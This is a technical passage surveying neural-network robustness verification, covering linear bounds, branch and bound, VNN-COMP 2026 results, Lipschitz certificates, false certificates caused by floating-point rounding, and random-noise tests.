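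4. Find the minimum of the resulting linear function over the perturbation set. It equals the function's value at the original input minus the radius times the dual norm of its coefficients, as for a linear model.

Both units stay on for every change to P of up to 0.25, so no approximation is needed. Substitution gives (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 2·x2 + 0.5. The x1 terms cancel, which doesn't happen in interval propagation. The minimum is 0.5 − 2r, which reaches zero at r = 0.25, so the method certifies the full distance of 0.25.

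At Q, both units are undecided for radii above 0.5, and the certified radius depends on α. With α = 0, the method certifies 0.75, the same as interval propagation. With equal slopes for the lower and upper lines, it certifies only 0.68. Fast-Lin, an early verifier, always used equal slopes. Its successor CROWN chooses the lower slope separately for each unit, and α-CROWN improves these slopes iteratively, using the gradient of the final bound.

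### The limit of bounding one unit at a time

Even with the best slopes, the certified radius can be smaller than the true distance. The point R = (0.1, 0) from the section on searches has an l-infinity distance of 0.25, but linear bounds certify at most 0.23. At a radius of 0.24, the lowest margin in the perturbation set is 0.02, which occurs at (0.24, −0.24), among other points. The second unit outputs 0.48 there, but its upper line allows 0.52. That difference lowers the bound on the margin to −0.02, so the answer is "unknown". Changing α doesn't help, and no straight line below the current upper line stays above the unit's output over its whole range.

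Salman and colleagues showed that the same kind of limit applies to every method that approximates units one at a time. The best approximation of a single undecided unit is the triangle between max(0, z) and the upper line. Some of these verifiers solve the problem directly, while others solve its dual, an equivalent problem with one variable per constraint, but neither approach can give a tighter bound than the triangles do.

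They then computed this best bound to measure how far the faster methods fall short of it. The computation took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, where every pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exact program ran for at most an hour per image.

| Robust accuracy | Adversarial training | Training for provability |
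|---|---|---|
| Certified by a fast single-unit method | 28.7% | 81.7% |
| Certified by the best single-unit method | 38.4% | 82.8% |
| Certified by the exact program | 65.6% | 85.6% |
| Upper limit from known flips | 83.8% | 85.6% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best single-unit method certified 10 points more than the fast one but 27 points less than the exact program, so better approximations of single units would have gained little. For the network trained to be easy to verify, all the methods came close to the true value.

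Salman and colleagues also measured distances on ten digit images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, a search found flips at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii. Some of this gap may exist because the search missed closer flips.

### Branching on undecided units

Verifiers can get past this limit by splitting the problem into cases. Branch and bound works as follows:

1. Compute a linear bound on the margin. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
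2. Otherwise, choose an undecided unit and create two subproblems, one in which the unit is on and one in which it is off.
3. Bound each subproblem, and discard those with a positive bound.
4. Split the remaining subproblems again, until none are left or one of them yields a counterexample.

One split, on whether the second unit is on or off, is enough for R at a radius of 0.24. If the unit is off, it subtracts nothing, and the margin is at least 0.5. If it is on, its output is exactly x1 − x2. Using the lower line with α = 1 for the first unit then gives a bound of 2·x2 + 0.5, which is at least 0.02. Both bounds are positive, so no flip exists. The same split works for every radius below 0.25.

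| Input | Interval propagation | Linear bounds | Linear bounds and one split | True l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each round of splitting can double the number of subproblems, so 20 undecided units can produce about a million. A large image network can have thousands of such units. Verifiers therefore carefully select which unit to split and bound many subproblems at once on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool in recent competitions, also adds cutting planes, which are constraints that link several units and can tighten the bounds without further splits. For networks with few inputs, splitting the input ranges can be more efficient than splitting units.

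### Training networks to be easy to verify

Adversarial training makes flips harder to find without making it easier to prove that none exist. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained five such networks and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first ten test images for each. It verified none of the images within the 1,000-second limit.

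Certified training includes the proof in the training objective. For each training image, it computes a lower bound on the margins over the whole perturbation set, usually by interval propagation, and adjusts the weights to raise that bound. The resulting networks keep the intervals narrow. Linear bounds are tighter than interval bounds, but training on them has consistently given worse results. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the shape of the objective, which has more jumps and is harder to optimise when the bounds are tighter.

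Training on intervals alone costs a lot of accuracy, so recent methods mix two losses:

training loss = (1 − w) × loss on an adversarial example + w × loss at the interval bounds

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes the first term by training the network to give an altered image the same category probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the original. Reducing w raises accuracy on unchanged images. It also raises certified accuracy at first, but below a certain value of w, certified accuracy drops steeply. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change causes an error, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

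The table compares AD-CERT with interval-only training and with two networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, one with seven layers and a wider version of it. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. Each cell gives accuracy on unchanged images, then certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
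| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| VNN-COMP network | 83.5% / 66.0% | 57.2% / 35.5% | 41.2% / 27.8% |
| VNN-COMP network, wider | 85.4% / 60.3% | 57.7% / 34.6% | 41.9% / 28.4% |

At a radius of 8/255, the standard for CIFAR-10, all four have proofs for only about 35 percent of images. SortNet, a specialised design whose output can change no faster than its input, reached 40.4 percent at that radius but only 56.9 percent at 2/255.

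The main drawback of making robustness provable is lower accuracy on unchanged images. Compared with their adversarially trained teachers, the AD-CERT networks lost 9.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 19.9 points at 8/255 and 6.7 points on TinyImageNet. They lost less robustness, if any. At 2/255, the AD-CERT network's robust accuracy is between 65.1 percent, the share the verifier proved, and 68.4 percent, the share that survived AutoAttack. The teacher's is at most 72.4 percent, but it could be well below that because almost none of it was proved, so the AD-CERT network might even be more robust.

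Certified accuracy can also be low because of the verifier's limits. For the wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3 percent of images, against 6.6 percent for the narrower one. If none of these images had a flip within that radius, certified accuracy would rise to 74.6 percent for the wider network and 72.6 percent for the narrower one. The figures in the table therefore don't show which network is more robust.

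### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. α,β-CROWN ranked first of seven tools in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), and first of 13 in 2026, according to results the organisers presented in July.

Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an "unknown" scores zero. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of instances gets 100. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 in the main (regular) track, which contained 24 sets and 3,373 instances.

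| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Total solved | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
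| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner solved 94 percent of the instances in a collection that researchers assembled to compare tools, so its success rate on other networks may differ. The tools were also entered in different numbers of problem sets, which affects their totals. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

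SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal verifier that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but does not branch. With these basic techniques, it found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the competition winner but only 27 percent as many proofs.

The last column of the table also includes missing counterexamples, so not every entry is a false proof. Agate's developer attributes many of its errors to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The correct answer is unknown for most instances, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A special rule covers borderline cases that depend on rounding. An accepted proof may therefore still be wrong. For example, the organisers accepted 204 "proved" answers from SobolBox, even though it bases them on sampling and optimisation, which cannot rule out a flip. The organisers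 hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

One set of 60 instances shows that even networks trained for easy verification have some images that the best tools can't solve in the time allowed. The set covers six networks with certified training, including the ones in the accuracy table above. α,β-CROWN was first run on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000. The set contains ten images per network, three of them from the timeouts, across four levels of difficulty. In the competition, which allowed an average of six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing.

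### Which networks are within reach

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set of problems includes image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, and the two leading tools solved 20 of its 21 instances. But only five inputs vary in these problems, each within a small range. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and some of its instances allow only one pixel to change.

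Verifiers can now handle networks with a few million parameters when every pixel of a small image can change. α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 instances on two classifiers for 100 kinds of object, which had 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. It proved that no flip exists within the radius in 127 instances and found counterexamples in 33. The time limit was 100 seconds per image, and the organisers of the test set had already removed images that basic linear bounds could verify.

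Some problem sets use smaller versions of larger architectures. The two vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images have at most 76,000 parameters, and one object detector has its original core replaced by a much smaller network. In the text problems, the verifier checks only a classifier of about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that converts sentences into the classifier's inputs.

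GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 46,000 times as many as the larger of the two classifiers for 100 kinds of object. Verifiers can handle small control networks, like those for collision avoidance, at the size engineers would use. They are still far from producing a proof that covers the whole network for large image and language models.

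## Slope bounds and rounding errors

Verifiers that split a network into cases run out of time on large networks. A proof that relies only on a limit on how fast the score margin can change takes much less computation. It can cover networks with two billion parameters, but only if they were trained to keep that limit low. Like most of the proofs in the previous section, it assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Rounding can cause a flip within a radius where a proof has ruled out flips.

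### A certificate from the steepest slope

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the greatest rate at which its output can change per unit of change in its input. Let L be this constant for the score margin m, or any larger number. A change d to the input then lowers the margin by at most L × ‖d‖, so no flip exists within a radius r if

m(x) > L × r

The certified radius is therefore m(x)/L. For a linear model, L is the dual norm of the weights, and the formula gives the exact distance because the margin falls at the same rate all the way to the boundary. For a neural network, L is the fastest rate at which the margin falls anywhere, so m(x)/L is usually smaller than the true distance and never exceeds it.

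The usual way to obtain L is to multiply limits for the individual layers. The spectral norm of a weight matrix, ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector in l2. A hidden unit max(0, ·) never moves two values farther apart, so it contributes a factor of 1. Two inputs a distance δ apart are therefore at most ‖W1‖ × δ apart after the first layer, at most ‖W2‖ × ‖W1‖ × δ apart after the second, and so on:

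L = ‖W1‖ × ‖W2‖ × … × ‖Wk‖

In the two-input network, the first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which lengthens every vector by a factor of √2. The output layer subtracts the second unit from the first, and its norm is also √2. The product of the two norms is 2, which equals the network's steepest slope. This bound therefore gives the l2 radius of 0.25 from the first section at both P and Q, which is exact at P and about four times too small at Q.

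A network with several categories needs a slope limit for each pair. Adding the limits for the two scores is valid but gives a looser bound than necessary. Suppose category A's score in the example is max(0, x1 + x2) + 0.5 and category B's is max(0, x1 − x2). Each score has a steepest slope of √2, so the sum is 2.83 and the certified radius shrinks to 0.18. The sum would be exact only if A's score fell fastest in the same direction that B's rose fastest, but those directions are at right angles. Limiting the slope of the difference gives 2 again.

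The product of the layers' norms can also be much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. The pair leaves positive inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a norm of 2 and the product is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million. This is why the method certifies practically nothing on ordinarily trained networks.

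A local slope limit has to hold only within the radius r around the input, so it can be smaller than a global one. Around Q the slope is zero up to an l2 distance of 0.71, and a local limit certifies that whole distance. But the analyst has to compute a local limit for every input, and a global limit only once per network.

### Training with the slope limit

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made global limits useful by including them in training. Their GloRo networks have one extra output, which stands for "cannot certify":

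extra score = the largest value of (score of category i + L_i × r) over all categories i except the winner

Here L_i is an upper bound on the slope of the winner's margin over category i. If the extra score is the highest, the network returns no answer. Otherwise, there is no flip within distance r. At P, the scores are 1.5 for A and 1 for B, as above. For r = 0.2, the extra score is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, which is below A's score, so the network returns A with a certificate. For r = 0.3, the extra score is 1.6, so the network returns no answer.

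During training the extra category is never the correct answer, so an ordinary training loss penalises each image that the network misclassifies or cannot certify. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help, since it raises L by the same factor. The weights have to change so that the margins grow relative to the steepest slope.

Leino and colleagues counted the test images that their networks classified correctly when unaltered, those for which a search found no flip, and those that had a certificate.

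| Data and l2 radius | Unchanged images | Survived search | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was more accurate (85.7 percent), but the method certified none of its images. Checking all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds because the certificate requires only one pass through the network.

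Part of the gap between the last two columns arises because the product of norms can overestimate the network's maximum slope. For the CIFAR-10 network, the product gave an upper bound of 15.8, while the steepest slope found by a search was 11.0. If 11.0 were the true maximum, the certified share would rise from 58 to about 64 percent. Close to the test images, the steepest slopes found averaged only 3.7, so local bounds might certify even more.

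In principle, a global slope limit can certify the same points as local limits. Suppose local limits certify a radius r at every point in some finite set. Points in different categories must then be more than 2r apart. Leino and colleagues construct a function whose output is the distance to the surfaces halfway between points of different categories, as in a nearest-neighbour classifier. Its slope never exceeds 1, and this global limit is enough to certify the same points. They prove only that such a function exists, and training may not find it.

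### Certificates for billion-parameter networks

The largest networks certified this way by 2026 have one and two billion parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) built them almost entirely from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. These matrices and their products all have a norm of exactly 1, so the slope bound doesn't loosen with depth. The hidden units take the absolute value of some features and leave the others unchanged, instead of applying max(0, ·), which discards negative values.

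Earlier designs kept a matrix orthogonal during training by rebuilding it from an unrestricted matrix at each step, which took a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues instead rotate the matrix slightly at each step, adding at most five matrix multiplications. They compute each rotation with a shortened formula whose small errors accumulate, so they also replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

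LipNeXt had to give up ordinary convolutional filters. The paper proves that a filter on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at the edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter merely shifts the image, so LipNeXt instead shifts some of its features by one position in each direction and uses its orthogonal matrices to mix them.

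The table compares LipNeXt on ImageNet with LiResNet and BRONet, two earlier designs that also rely on slope limits. Each cell gives accuracy on unchanged images, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | l2 radius 36/255 | l2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
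| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, the two-billion-parameter network's certified accuracy was only half a percentage point higher than that of the best BRONet, which has about 1/23 as many parameters but was trained on extra images. The gain at radius 1 is clearer, although the only earlier network compared there is the small LiResNet. The two LipNeXt columns describe different networks, because Hu and colleagues trained one for each radius.

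A larger network can certify fewer images than a smaller one. On TinyImageNet, an older design with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2 percent of images at 36/255, while a LipNeXt with 256 million certified 35.0 percent. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy on unchanged images but lowered certified accuracy from 45.9 to 43.3 percent at 108/255, the largest radius tested. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set. With generated training images, a version with 512 million parameters reached 92.7 percent accuracy on unchanged images and 81.7 percent certified accuracy at 36/255. The GloRo network of 2021 certified 58.4 percent at that radius.

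These radii are small for changes that affect a whole image. An l2 radius of 36/255 lets one pixel value change by 36 brightness steps, but if all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change equally, each can change by only 0.65 of a step. Verifiers prove l-infinity radii of 2/255 and sometimes 8/255 on much smaller networks. Leino and colleagues found that the corresponding product of norms is loose in l-infinity, so slope certificates have worked best in l2.

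### CLEVER, an estimate from sampled slopes

Most existing networks have no useful global limit, and a valid local limit is expensive to compute. CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for Network Robustness), which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, estimates the local limit from a sample instead:

1. Draw many random points within a chosen distance of the input.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the score margin and take its dual norm.
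3. Divide the points into batches, and record the largest value in each batch.
4. Fit a distribution to these maxima and use its upper end as the estimate of L. The method comes from extreme value theory, which is also used to estimate the worst possible flood from yearly records.
5. Divide the margin at the input by the estimated L. With several categories, do this for each one and keep the smallest result.

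CLEVER avoids one failure of the first-order estimate, which is infinite on the flat part of the two-input network. The slope is 2 at many of the random points within 0.5 of (−0.1, 0), so CLEVER returns 0.25 for that input, below the true distance of 0.42. It also runs on large image networks, where its scores agreed with the sizes of the decision-flipping changes found by strong searches.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER was meant to supply the lower bound that searches can't, but gradient masking makes both overestimate the distance. Suppose the two-input network first rounds each input to the nearest hundredth. The slope is then zero wherever it exists, so CLEVER estimates L as zero and returns an infinite distance, or whatever maximum the analyst has set,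 although the true distance at P is still about 0.25.

CLEVER resists milder masking because, like many searches, it uses the scores rather than the softmax confidences, and because it samples many points, so one flat spot doesn't determine the result. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded to the problem of steps such as rounding with an extension that runs the network with the rounding step in place but calculates the slope as if that step were a smooth function, such as one that returns its input unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. In the example, the extension would restore a slope of 2 and an estimate of 0.25.

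The extension works only if the analyst has recognised the masking and has a suitable substitute for the step that causes it. It also doesn't answer the more general objection that sampling can miss steep regions. If a steep region fills a billionth of the space around an input, 500,000 random points have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting it, and the fitted distribution can't account for a slope unlike any in the sample. CLEVER can help compare networks that don't mask their gradients, but its output is not a certified radius.

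### Proofs about exact numbers, programs that round

Most neural networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after each operation. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the first addition rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216. In 64-bit arithmetic, or with the subtraction first, it gives 1. A network's output therefore depends on the number format and on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

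A proof that holds for exact numbers can fail for a program that rounds them. At P, a radius one billionth short of 0.25 leaves a margin of two billionths at the worst allowed input. Rounding a single number near 1 to 32 bits can introduce an error thirty times that margin. If a certified radius exceeds the size of a known flip, rounding may be the reason, even though the mathematics of both methods is correct.

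Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately constructed inputs that a network put in a different category despite a certificate ruling this out. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier built on a mixed-integer solver, and adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They darkened a certified test image until it only just kept its certificate. They then used the verifier to find the allowed input with the lowest margin, and made tiny random changes to that input until rounding errors moved it into another category. The changes were around two ten-millionths of the brightness range.

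Jia and Rinard did this for five ways of computing convolutions in the software library PyTorch and found false certificates for each. The five have different rounding errors, so an input that flips the category under one may not flip it under another. Because Jia and Rinard chose images at the very edge of a certificate, their results don't show how often ordinary test images have false certificates. They also showed that someone who controls the network's weights can make CROWN return wrong answers. This matters if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger.

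Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of sound verifier. A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds on what the network would output in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier rounds. A practically sound one gives correct bounds on every output the network can produce where it actually runs. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness. For instance, interval propagation with outward rounding always produces an interval that contains the exact sum, but the interval can miss a value that the program gets by adding the same numbers in another order.

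To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues built hidden behaviour into a digit classifier, using sums whose results depend on numerical precision or the order of addition. The network was 98.11 percent accurate in most settings, but only 0.11 percent accurate in those that triggered the hidden behaviour. One version failed on a graphics processor when given images one at a time, but worked normally on the same processor when given ten at a time.

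Eight verifiers were tested in ten configurations on 100 images. All ten configurations missed the trigger based on precision, which did work in practice. Of the triggers based on the order of addition, all ten detected the easiest, six missed a harder one, and none detected the hardest. The hardest trigger did not activate in any of the eight computing environments tested, so the failure to detect it concerns orders of addition that are possible but may be rare.

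Because these networks were built to deceive, the results show that a certificate offers little protection against a dishonest supplier, but they leave open how much rounding matters for an honest one. Searches are less exposed to rounding errors. If an analyst finds a flip by running the deployed program, the program does change its answer there, even if exact arithmetic would give a different result.

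### False certificates from slope limits

Slope bounds usually certify a distance much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, but Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this margin doesn't always cover rounding errors. He tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that works with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the networks it certified ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

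In his first experiment, Murray looked for any false certificate. He used DeepFool to push test images across the decision boundary, then bisected back towards the original images to find points almost exactly on the boundary. He collected 30 false certificates on each of three networks, one each for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. The radii ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic and were below 10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit arithmetic.

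He then searched around ordinary test images at the usual l2 radii, 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, and found no certified image with a flip inside its radius. For most images, m(x) is well above L × r, and L usually overstates how fast the margin falls, which adds more slack. Rounding errors would have to exceed the combined slack to break a certificate, and in these networks they are tiny. The search could have missed some flips, but the result suggests that rounding poses little risk to an honest user of these three networks.

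In the third experiment, an adversary could alter the weights. The alteration lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within the radius that the running network put in a different category.

| Altered network | l2 radius | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
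|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums, since the search may have missed other cases. In each case both images had ordinary whole-number pixel values, so limiting the inputs to real image files wouldn't have prevented the errors.

The alteration makes some values inside the network very large, but they cancel before they affect the scores. In exact arithmetic, the scores and the slope limit barely change, so a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish the altered network from the original. But rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers involved, as in the sum with 16,777,216, and they remain after the large values cancel. In the MNIST network, the alteration made the rounding errors about a million times larger, while the room to spare in each certificate stayed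 much the same.

### What a corrected certificate costs

A larger L can't solve the problem. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are as close together as the number format allows, so the change per unit of distance can be enormous. Murray instead keeps the L of the exact network and adds separate allowances for rounding:

computed margin > L × r + E_centre + E_ball

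E_centre covers the rounding error at the original input, where the certifier measures the margin. E_ball covers the rounding error at every other input within r. The certifier calculates both by tracking the possible error through the network layer by layer, and it also checks that no value can grow too large for the number format. Both allowances hold for any order of addition, which addresses one of the weaknesses that Szász and colleagues exploited. They assume a stated precision, so the user must know which format the network will run in.

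The standard way of computing a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so it can make L slightly too small, which can produce a false certificate. Murray uses a method that approaches the true value from above and accounts for rounding errors in the computation.

The stricter test certifies fewer inputs. The table gives the share of test inputs certified, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. The results in the last column use an extra run of the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

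| Data and l2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS), 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

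The loss is between 0.2 and 6.1 points on five of the networks and 27.2 points on CIFAR-10. The allowance for rounding grows with the length of the input vector, while the term L × r grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 has long input vectors and a small radius, so the allowance was on average slightly larger than L × r. For the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same architecture, the allowance was 8 percent of L × r. That network lost only 1.2 points, so network size isn't the cause of the larger loss on CIFAR-10.

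The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments and certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-time calculation of up to about three minutes per network.

Including rounding errors can lower certified accuracy more for other methods than for Murray's. Murray also tested GPUPoly, a verifier based on linear bounds. On the CIFAR-10 network, including rounding reduced the share of images that GPUPoly both certified and classified correctly from 41.3 to 3.0 percent, even though the settings undercounted its 32-bit rounding errors. With Murray's method and partly measured rounding, the share fell from 36.0 to 27.5 percent. GPUPoly had the easier task because it had to cover a smaller set of changes.

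Murray's method certifies nothing on any of his networks in 16-bit arithmetic. This limits what the certificates for billion-parameter networks guarantee in practice. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in a 16-bit format, but their certificate assumes exact arithmetic. Nobody has shown that the certificate still holds when such a network also runs in 16 bits after training, with the rounding errors that introduces.

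Murray's own guarantee has some gaps. A computer has checked the proofs of his theorems but not the Python program that applies them. The program handles only plain networks of fully connected layers with max(0, ·) units. The theory doesn't cover the combined operations and special hardware routines that many graphics processors use.

### Counterexamples within the tolerance

Rounding also makes verification competitions hard to judge. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and several other entrants among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. If one tool reports a proof that no input in a region flips the label, and another finds an input that flips it by a margin very close to zero, both results may be correct for slightly different calculations.

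Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed small violations of the constraints when checking a counterexample. This could make a solvable problem out of an unsolvable one, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance for inputs, so the submitted input must lie exactly within the perturbation set. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program and look at the output:

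- If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample exactly, the tool gets full points, and any tool that claimed a proof gets the penalty for a wrong answer.
- If the output meets them only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample doesn't count against a claimed proof.

For example, suppose a counterexample needs a margin of zero or below, and the organisers' program computes 0.00005. The tool that submitted it loses no points, because the flip may occur in exact arithmetic. A rival tool that claimed a proof also keeps its points, because the flip may exist only because of rounding.

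Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so a counterexample that passes without tolerance may still fail on another machine if its margin is close enough to zero. Using the same software for every check makes the competition's verdicts repeatable, but it doesn't show whether such an input is a flip in every program that runs the network.

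## Random noise, flip probability and randomized smoothing

Verifiers and slope bounds need a network's weights, but a much simpler test only runs the model. It adds random noise to an input many times and counts how often the category changes, to estimate the flip probability. This estimate is weak evidence of how close the nearest flip is, especially when the input has thousands of features. But a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of its input has a certified radius, even when the network is far too large for a verifier.

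### Counting flips under noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to each feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the decision boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part also has standard deviation s, however many features there are. For a flat boundary at l2 distance d:

flip probability = Φ(−d/s)

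Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. At P = (1, 0) in the two-input network, d is 0.25, so with s = 0.1 the flip probability is Φ(−2.5) = 0.0062, or about one draw in 160. The boundary has a corner, but it is too far from P to affect this figure. At Q, where d is 1.06, the same noise flips the category less than once in 10^25 draws.

Even when no draw produces a flip, the draws give an upper bound on the flip probability. If the probability is p, the chance of seeing no flip in n draws is (1 − p)^n, which is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 draws without a flip, an analyst can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the flip probability is below about 0.3 percent.

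That limit applies only to the noise in the test. With s = 0.05, the flip probability at P is about 3 in 10 million, so 1,000 draws would almost certainly show no flip, although the boundary is still only 0.25 away. Small differences in the type of noise can matter too. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy images. It classified 57 percent of very noisy images correctly when the noise was added in memory. On a public set with the same kind of noise, stored as compressed JPEG files, it classified only 10 percent correctly, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

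### Why noise misses a close boundary

Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in each of n features has a length of about s√n, but its component perpendicular to any particular flat boundary is typically only about s, or 1/√n of that length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3072 is about 55, so the noise must be about 55 times as long as the distance to the boundary before this component typically matches that distance. At that noise level, about 16 percent of draws cross the boundary.

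Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved a similar result for changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the input. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε, then

flip probability ≤ ½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

When the ball's radius is five times the distance to the boundary, this limit is 0.48 with two features and about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with 3,072.

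They also ran the test on real networks, most of which they had trained to tell two categories apart. They changed each image along the slope of the training loss until the network's predicted category changed, and recorded the size of the change to the image. They then drew 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that size. The table gives the share of test images that the network got wrong after at least one of the 2,000 changes, counting only images for which the first search had succeeded. Each figure is the median over several pairs of categories.

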